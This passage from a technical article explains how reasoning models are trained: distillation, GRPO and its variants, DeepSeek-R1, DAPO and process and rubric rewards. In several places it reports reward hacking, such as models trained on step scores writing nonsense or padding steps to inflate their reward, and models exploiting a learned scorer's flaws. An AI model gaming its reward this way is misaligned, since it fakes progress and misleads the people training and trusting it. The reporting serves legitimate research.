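Even so, the pattern fits LIMO's result, since Ye and colleagues ranked solutions largely by structure. It seems to conflict with STaR, where bad reasoning in the training set did real harm. The difference is probably due to the student model. GPT-J still had to learn how to add, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 84.8% on MATH-500 before it was trained on any traces. Li and colleagues also got similar gains by training fewer than 5% of the parameters, which suggests that the student was learning how to organise its work more than it was learning new mathematics.

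### Traces in earlier stages of training

Developers can also introduce traces before fine-tuning, during mid-training. In this stage, between pretraining and the final training, the model continues to predict the next token, but on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) isolates the effect of mid-training with artificial problems built from known operations, which let the researchers control everything the model had seen. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training.

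The variety of the traces may be part of the reason. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), models trained on several approaches to each problem gained more from later reinforcement learning. They then began to combine approaches within one trace, which none of the mid-training examples explicitly showed.

Results from small fine-tuning sets are harder to interpret if the base model already saw reasoning traces in pretraining, because training on 817 more may only bring out a format it had already learned. DeepSeek tried to rule this out in one of its reinforcement-learning experiments by choosing a model released in August 2024, before o1 existed. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) notes that an earlier study found gains from adding question-and-answer data to pretraining but did not test whether they last through heavy fine-tuning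 on traces and reinforcement learning.

### The student inherits the teacher's length and habits

*Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) prunes training traces to different lengths and measures how closely student models copy those lengths. On GSM8K, a student trained on full traces wrote 189 tokens on average. Students trained on traces pruned to 90%, 80% and 70% of full length wrote 161, 148 and 134 tokens, so their outputs shrank roughly in proportion to the traces.

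Li and colleagues measured a much larger difference. A student trained on QwQ's long traces wrote an average of 3,972 tokens on MATH-500 problems and 15,902 on AIME problems, while one trained on short NuminaMath solutions wrote 515 and 687. The long-trace student also scored far higher on the AIME, at 40.0% against 13.3%, although the training sets differ in quality as well as length. It wrote about four times as much on the harder benchmark, so imitation can teach a model to roughly match length to difficulty.

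Students can also learn unwanted habits from their teachers. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) examines a method in which the student writes its own responses and a teacher supplies the target probabilities for each token. When the teacher had used thinking, students tested with thinking turned off gave responses 2.72 to 5.82 times as long as the original model's, and up to 69.9% of those responses contained a stray thinking token. Most of the apparent improvement in direct answers came from students thinking when thinking was supposed to be off.

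Long traces may also be unsuitable for small student models. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* cites findings that small students learn better from short solutions, can lose accuracy after training on even a small number of long traces, and do not always benefit from the strongest teacher. LIMO, a much larger model, sometimes repeated itself at the end of long outputs, and Ye and colleagues then had to extract its most likely final answer.

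The loss has no term for whether stopping was the right decision. Suppose 1,000 training traces have just stated the correct answer, and 100 end there while 900 go on to check it. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, the loss is lowest when it stops with probability 0.1. That probability would be the same whether the 900 checks caught many errors or none. Filtering for correct answers does not help, because a correct trace of 2,000 tokens and one of 10,000 both pass, and the longer one contributes five times as many terms to the loss. Traces longer than the training limit, typically 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, are often cut off and then contain no example of stopping.

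The examples also show when the teacher stopped, but the student may need to stop at a different point. A weaker student makes more mistakes and might need more checks. Ordinary fine-tuning trains it only on the teacher's text, so it gets no practice recovering from its own errors.

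## How does reinforcement learning produce thinking traces from a check on the final answer?

Reinforcement learning needs only questions whose answers a program can check, not the finished traces that a model copies in supervised fine-tuning. STaR approximated reinforcement learning by keeping only the model's correct samples. Full reinforcement learning also uses the incorrect ones, and it produced the first reasoning models.

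### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 included two plots showing that the model's accuracy on the AIME rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent thinking about each problem. Both plots show compute on a logarithmic scale, so equal gains in accuracy required multiplying the compute. According to the announcement, the model learned during training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one wasn't working.

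OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, reward or training questions it used for o1. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, inferred that OpenAI had trained o1 on large numbers of synthetic traces, but could not tell how it selected them. OpenAI also hid the raw traces, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor them. Other developers therefore had to work out their own methods. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview before the end of 2024, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published an account of how it trained DeepSeek-R1.

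### Answers that a program can check

For mathematics, the prompt specifies a fixed format for the final answer, such as putting it inside a box. A program extracts the answer and compares it with the known solution, using algebra software to match equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5. For programming, a program runs the model's code on a set of tests. DeepSeek's training questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The company left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

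Some researchers rewrite questions to make the answers easier to check. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned every answer into a whole number. For example, if the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new question gave the answer's form as k − m√n and asked for k + m + n, which is 19.

A check on the final answer also rewards lucky guesses, which are common on multiple-choice questions. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a model trained without any other developer's traces, describes converting most of these questions into open-ended ones. The company also looked for errors in the answer key. When its strongest solver rarely agreed with the key, a judge model compared the key's answer with the solver's most common answer, without knowing which was which. If the judge preferred the solver's answer, the company dropped the question.

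### One round of training

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ rollouts.
2. A program checks each rollout $i$ and gives it a reward $r_i$.
3. The training procedure computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
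4. It then raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage, and lowers the probability of every token in the others.

The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$:

| Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
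|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If one of the correct rollouts has 4,000 tokens, all 4,000 get the same advantage of +1.73.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. If one of the eight rollouts is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38, and the wrong one gets −2.65.

When all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, so the rewards have no effect on the model. This means that learning from very hard questions takes a lot of compute. If a model solves a question 2% of the time, about 72% of groups of 16 contain no correct rollout. With groups of 128, the figure falls to about 8%, but each group takes eight times as much compute.

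### The GRPO objective

Writing rollouts takes a lot of computation, so developers use each batch for several updates. DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 smaller batches and made one update with each. By the last update, the model had already changed 15 times since it wrote the rollouts. GRPO corrects for this by comparing the current probability of each token with its original one:

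$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

In the token-by-token form that Yu and colleagues give, training then maximises the average over questions of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

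- $x$ is the question, $y_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, $T_i$ is its length in tokens and $y_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token.
- $p_\theta$ is the model being updated, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the version that wrote the rollouts.
- The clip function leaves $\rho_{i,t}$ alone if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise moves it to the nearer limit. A common value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.
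- $D_{i,t}$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts.

At the first update, every ratio is 1, and each token's gradient is its advantage times $\nabla \log p_\theta$, as in the derivation for STaR. Clipping matters in later updates, where it keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. If a token from a correct rollout originally had a probability of 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops growing once the token's probability passes 0.6, so the token no longer contributes to the update. If the rollout was wrong, this happens once the probability falls below 0.4.

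The last term estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $u = p_{\text{ref}}/p_\theta$ for the token in question,

$$D_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1$$

This term is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the model gives a token half the probability that the reference model does, $u = 2$ and the term is 0.31. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a $\beta$ of 0.001 and a new reference model every 400 steps, so the term restrained the model only weakly.

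GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses the same clipping but gets its baseline from a second network. This network, often as large as the model, predicts the final reward from a partial response. The reward is hard to predict when the model may later reverse what it has written. DeepSeek found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on the MATH problems when PPO used a common default setting, but came close after tuning. GRPO's main advantage was therefore that it needed less memory, computation and tuning.

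### How checking spreads without its own reward

The reward depends on the final answer, not on how the model reached it. But habits that make right answers more likely still tend to become more common during training.

Suppose a model checks its work in 10% of its rollouts, and gets 40% of those right and 20% of the others. It is then right 22% of the time overall, and the standard deviation of its reward is 0.41. Rollouts with a check have an average advantage of +0.43, while the rest average −0.05. Most rollouts with a check fail, and these failures make checking less likely, but the successes increase its likelihood by more. If checking made no difference to accuracy, both averages would be zero.

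Training can make backtracking and later stopping more common in the same way. If rollouts that end early tend to be wrong, training lowers the probability of the end-of-thinking token at those early positions.

The method assigns credit crudely. When the final answer is correct, training reinforces a mistake the model later fixed as much as the correction, and when the answer is wrong, it makes the sound steps less likely too. These errors average out only over many rollouts, which is one reason some researchers reward individual steps instead. Training also cannot reinforce the habit of checking work unless the model already does it sometimes. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the original model lacked.

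### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to test how far this method could go without fine-tuning on worked traces. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the required tags. DeepSeek avoided scoring the reasoning with a neural network because it had seen models learn to exploit the flaws of such scorers.

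Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, about 5.3 million in total, and took 512 GPUs about 198 hours. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 responses. Most of the improvement on MATH came from the harder problems. Accuracy on the hardest of its five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while the model solved the easy problems reliably from early on.

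The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although length was not part of the reward. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. In one trace from the middle of training, the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation.

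Part of this growth came from DeepSeek raising the token cap from 32,768 to 65,536 at step 8,200, when both accuracy and length jumped. The word "wait" became frequent around the same time, so the higher cap may have contributed to that too.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 needed more stages

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. It was also poor at following instructions and at general requests, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek therefore built DeepSeek-R1 in four stages, starting again from the same base model:

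1. **Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable traces.** DeepSeek collected correct traces from R1-Zero and had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.
2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning questions.** DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and slightly lowered programming scores.
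3. **Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples.** This is the set that DeepSeek also used for distillation, with reasoning traces from the stage-two model and examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
4. **Reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests.** Trained reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer use the model's reward kept rising while its programming got worse.

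Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. In the table, IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval 2.0 compares its answers to general requests with those of another model:

| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
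| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The extra stages made the model much more useful in general but only slightly better at the AIME. R1 did worse than R1-Zero on some reasoning tests, scoring 71.5% against 75.8% on GPQA Diamond and 78.8% against 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad.

### DAPO's repairs

Other groups had trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results. Yu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO and reached 30% on the 2024 AIME, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reached with its own reinforcement learning on the same base model. They traced the gap to several problems and fixed them in a method they call DAPO.

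**Clipping range.** The model's rollouts soon became nearly identical, which left little to compare within a group. This was partly because the upper clipping limit is a multiple of a token's old probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token at 0.9 can rise to 1, but a token at 0.01 can only reach 0.012, so an unusual step that worked becomes only slightly more likely. DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. If a token's probability rose to the limit with every batch of rollouts, it would go from 1% to 50% in about 16 batches instead of 22.

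**Dynamic sampling.** As training progresses, the model answers more of the questions correctly in every one of their rollouts, and all the rollouts in such a group have zero advantage. DAPO discards groups that are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This requires more rollouts per step, but the model reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer steps.

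**Token-level loss.** GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each rollout, then across rollouts, so a token in a 10,000-token rollout counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token rollout. As a result, the model learns less from good long traces and is penalized less for gibberish and repetition in bad ones. DAPO instead averages once over all the tokens in the group. GRPO's averaging also affects trace length.

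**Overlong rollouts.** A rollout that hits the token cap normally counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. Yu and colleagues first left such rollouts out of the update, which made training more stable. They then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows gradually to −1 at the cap of 20,480.

They also dropped the KL term, on the grounds that a model learning to write long traces has to move far from where it started. Adding the repairs one at a time gave these results:

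| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---:|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + leaving out overlong rollouts | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

DAPO passed DeepSeek's 47% with half as many training steps. The size of each gain depends on the order in which Yu and colleagues added the repairs, so the table does not show that dynamic sampling matters most. They averaged each score over 32 attempts at the test, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

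### GSPO and CISPO

Two other methods change how the ratio $\rho$ enters the update. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one ratio for the whole response. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains the reasoning: the reward belongs to the whole response, so the correction should too. As *HISPO* (2026) sets out, the ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

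$$s_i = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/T_i}$$

The exponent keeps the number manageable. If each of 5,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product of their probability ratios is about $4 \times 10^{21}$, but the geometric mean is 1.01.

One aim of GSPO was to stabilise the training of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A small update can change which subnetworks handle a token, so its individual ratio can jump. According to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), the drawback is that GSPO applies the same correction to every token in a response, and stable training often requires narrow clipping limits that slow learning.

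GSPO's benefit may come from clipping whole responses rather than from weighting them by the ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO-style training of a mixture-of-experts model with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, though this was a preliminary test with one model and one dataset. GSPO remains in use, and *Glasseek* (2026) builds on it to train search agents.

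CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, deals with the tokens that clipping removes. Suppose earlier updates have raised a token from a correct rollout from 0.01 to 0.03. Its ratio is 3, so GRPO ignores it for the rest of the batch. CISPO instead maximises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,\varepsilon_{\max})\big)\,A_i \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

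Here $T$ is the total number of tokens, and "sg" (stop-gradient) means that training treats the expression in brackets as a fixed number. CISPO limits each token's weight in the update but never removes the token, so rare tokens that led to a right answer keep contributing.

### How results scale with compute

Comparisons at a single training budget can mislead, because one method may improve quickly and then level off while another overtakes it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore compared whole learning curves, in a study led from Meta that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back from the same set. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

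$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the share of rollouts that are correct after training compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. Here $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, not an advantage. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, for example, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times. Further training then adds little, so only a change that raises $A$ can help much.

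Khatri and colleagues found that some choices raise the ceiling and others mostly change how fast a model approaches it:

- GSPO and CISPO both had much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. CISPO did slightly better than GSPO late in training.
- More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that writes rollouts and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. If one gives 0.010 and the other 0.012, the ratio is already 1.2 before the model has learned anything.
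- Letting the model keep writing rollouts while updates were under way saved idle time. It sped up training considerably but left the ceiling about the same.
- The choice of how to normalise advantages made little difference, even when they left out the division by the standard deviation.

The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero on older chips. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Such predictions can help a laboratory stop an unpromising run early. The prediction applies to problems like those in training, although AIME scores also rose steadily.

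The ceiling depends on both the model and the recipe. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated with these results) reports that a larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Longer rollouts and larger batches also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress.

Khatri and colleagues class length penalties and the way a loss averages over tokens as changes that mainly affect how fast a model improves. Some of the gains in DAPO's table may therefore be progress that plain GRPO would have made later, if it had stayed stable for long enough.

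### A recipe from 2026: MAI-Thinking-1

By June 2026, developers had combined many of these repairs. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, from a model that had seen no reasoning traces. Like R1-Zero, it had to develop its traces through reinforcement learning. The training recipe keeps GRPO's advantage estimates and DAPO's token-level loss but changes most other parts of those methods.

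The company selects questions by how often the model solves them. The model first writes 16 rollouts per question, and the company keeps the question only if 5% to 80% of them are correct. The model then completes a group of 128 rollouts, and the company trains only on groups with 10% to 80% correct. This extends DAPO's filter to groups with, for example, only one correct rollout in 128, which also contain little to learn from.

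After each training step, the software adjusts the upper clipping limit based on an estimate of the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. The software raises the limit when entropy falls below a target, so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability, and lowers it when entropy is too high. The limit ranges from 2.5 to 5, far above DAPO's 1.28. Microsoft AI found that adjusting the limit this way worked better than adding a reward for entropy.

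As a second limit, Microsoft AI caps the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one at 50. GRPO does not clip a token from a wrong rollout if the token has become more likely since the model wrote it, because the update should reverse that rise. But if the token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.2, the ratio is 200, and a few such tokens can dominate the update.

Microsoft AI's reward adds a bonus for staying in English to the score for a correct answer and, for most of training, subtracts a small penalty for length. DeepSeek had used a language reward to make traces readable. Microsoft AI used one for that reason and also because mixed-language traces tended to appear when the rollout software and the training software computed different probabilities for the same tokens, a mismatch that eventually made training unstable. The cap on rollout length starts at about 8,000 tokens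 and doubles in stages to 128,000, which saves computation early on, when the model rarely benefits from long traces.

Early runs sometimes collapsed anyway. Going back to an earlier version of the model often failed because the damage had begun many steps before it became visible. Microsoft AI instead took about a million traces the model had generated during reinforcement learning, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on them and resumed reinforcement learning from there. Traces from several late versions of the model worked better than traces from the last version alone, possibly because they were more varied. The company used the same procedure to carry progress over to newer base models.

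Microsoft AI trained three specialist models in this way: one for science, mathematics and contest programming; one for software engineering and tool use; and one for helpfulness and safety. It merged them by fine-tuning a single model on their traces, then finished with a short round of reinforcement learning. The final model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 94.5% on the 2026 AIME. Those scores also reflect a newer base model and more than five million training questions, so they do not measure how much the changes to GRPO contributed.

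## What can be rewarded when a right-or-wrong check is missing or not enough?

A check on the final answer has two limits. It gives good and bad steps in a rollout the same credit, and it doesn't work for proofs, medical advice or short stories, which have no answer that a program can recognise. Researchers have tried to address the first limit with process rewards, which score individual steps, and the second with rubrics and with language models that act as judges. Most of these methods rely on a learned scorer, so the model in training can raise its reward by exploiting the scorer's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

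### Step labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared two kinds of reward model on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. An outcome reward model learns from final answers to predict, after each step, whether the solution will end correctly. A process reward model learns from human judgments of the steps. In this study, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect.

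At test time the language model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. People then read solutions that had reached the right answer and looked for faulty steps:

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Final-answer reward, as in STaR | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
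| Imitating worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone gave nearly the same accuracy as imitation, but far more faulty reasoning. The outcome reward model did almost as well as the process reward model. Its scores matched people's step labels more closely than the final-answer labels it was trained on, though Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to GSM8K. The last column is also noisy, since the 3.5% would be 0.5% if both raters had to find an error and 6.5% if one was enough.

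*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process labels on the harder MATH problems. People labelled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions were chosen because they had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model, which must therefore have misjudged at least one step. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

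The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one step drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17. When each method chose from 1,860 solutions per problem, the process model picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, the outcome model for 72.4% and a majority vote for 69.6%.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller, controlled comparison. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large process model in place of human labellers. Models trained on process labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. The researchers attribute this to credit assignment: most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that one is wrong adds little, while learning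 where the first error occurs also shows which steps were good.

These reward models only had to rank finished solutions, because Lightman and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning. Ranking is easier than supplying a reward, since the solutions do not change in response to the scores.

### Counting correct endings

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replace the human labellers with an automatic method. They define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they have a model continue from it several times and count how often it gets the answer right.

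In one of their problems, an arithmetic sequence starts at 18, its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven, and the task is to find the 13th term, which is −18. A wrong solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15*d* instead of 108 + 15*d*, where *d* is the difference between terms. With eight continuations from each step, the counts might look like this:

| Continue after | Correct endings | Soft label | Hard label |
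|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Naming the difference *d* | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Writing the sum as 90 + 15*d* | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Using that sum in an equation | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The soft label is the share of continuations that end correctly, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does. Here a single continuation went back and fixed the sum, so the false step gets a hard label of 1. This becomes more likely with more continuations. If each has a 5% chance of recovering from an error, the chance that at least one does is 19% with four continuations and 96% with 64. When the researchers labelled 160 steps by hand, the hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate with more. They still trained on hard labels, which were simpler to use and worked about as well as soft ones.

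On the real version of this wrong solution, the process model's score fell from 0.99 to 0.53 at the incorrect sum. An outcome model gave the wrong solution a higher score (0.84) than a correct one (0.73).

Wang, Li and colleagues also used the process model as a reward in PPO, with a score after every step. This raised Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. An outcome reward model raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, so scoring each step added about two points on each benchmark. After reinforcement learning, however, the process model was worse than a majority vote at choosing among the trained model's answers. Its choices on MATH-500 were 37.3% correct before the training, against 35.1% for the vote, and 41.1% correct afterwards, against 42.3%.

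*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) extended automatic labelling to 1.5 million step labels. Combining the resulting scorer with voting raised Gemini Pro's score on MATH-500 from 51% to 69.4%, but this again measures the effect of selecting answers, not of training the model.

### Why DeepSeek left process rewards out of R1

DeepSeek tried process rewards early in the development of R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three reasons:

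- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people cannot label enough steps.
- A learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still found such scorers useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the extra computation. The company says its failures do not prove that the approach cannot work.

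Long traces make the second problem worse. People labelling PRM800K could stop at the first mistake, but a reasoning model often finds the right method after a failed attempt. A scorer that penalises the failed attempt might discourage the model from exploring.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports such hacking in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which learned to write nonsense or unnecessary steps when trained on process scores. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, ten useful steps at 0.9 earn 9 points, while forty trivial ones at 0.95 earn 38. The paper proposes two remedies. One caps the reward for each step, so that a trivially safe step gains nothing from a very high score. The other rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores. Most of the scores cancel when these differences are added up, so the total stays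 bounded however many steps the model writes.

### Process rewards since R1

Recent methods mostly keep the final-answer check and add step scores to it. *PRPO* (2026) puts the step scores on a common scale and aligns them with the advantage from the final answer. It reports consistent gains over GRPO on mathematics benchmarks, which are more direct evidence for process rewards than a ranking test. The method still depends on the quality of the scorer, and the paper suggests that training on step scores alone may make the model collapse. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against using a learned step scorer as the main reward, because a model can exploit the scorer's systematic errors.

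GRPO may already provide some step-level credit, as *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) argues. Suppose five of eight rollouts begin with the same step and three of those five are correct. The three rollouts that begin differently are all wrong, so the group's mean reward is 0.375. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the shared step receives +0.625 three times and −0.375 twice, an average of +0.225. This average equals 0.6, the share of correct endings after that step, minus the group's mean of 0.375. The 0.6 is a soft label for the step, and the mean is the baseline subtracted from it.

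The drawback is that a step that appears in five rollouts has five times the influence of a step that appears in one, however good it is. A version of GRPO that corrects for this consistently outperformed standard GRPO. Long traces for the same question soon diverge, so this hidden credit probably applies mainly to their opening steps.

Other researchers try to get step scores without step labels. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes PRIME, which trains a second language model using only right-or-wrong labels. A token's reward depends on how much more probable the token is under that model than under a reference model. PRIME keeps updating the second model on fresh rollouts, which helps with the problem of an outdated scorer seen in *Math-Shepherd*. However, its token scores may not accurately measure a step's quality.

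A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one to read a solution, label each step and then predict whether the solution is correct. Only the final prediction is rewarded, but checking the steps accurately improves that prediction, so training reinforces the checking too. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 3,200 labelled solutions scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. It scored higher than prompted versions of GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus but lower than o1-mini. This result weakens DeepSeek's objection about labels, but ProcessBench does not test whether the reward model would stay accurate if another model were trained to maximize its scores.

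### Rubrics for answers without a key

For open-ended questions, the simplest reward is a language model's overall opinion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the judge a checklist for each question instead. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o writes the checklist from a reference answer, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judges the responses. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

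$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. Suppose a response calculates 780 correctly and recommends all of it:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
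|---|---:|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes |
| Explains that the acidosis calls for caution | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No |

The reward is 2.4/5.3, or 0.45. Dangerous advice gets nearly half the maximum, and GRPO would reinforce it if the other rollouts scored lower on average. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10.

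They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several such rewards and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| The response alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

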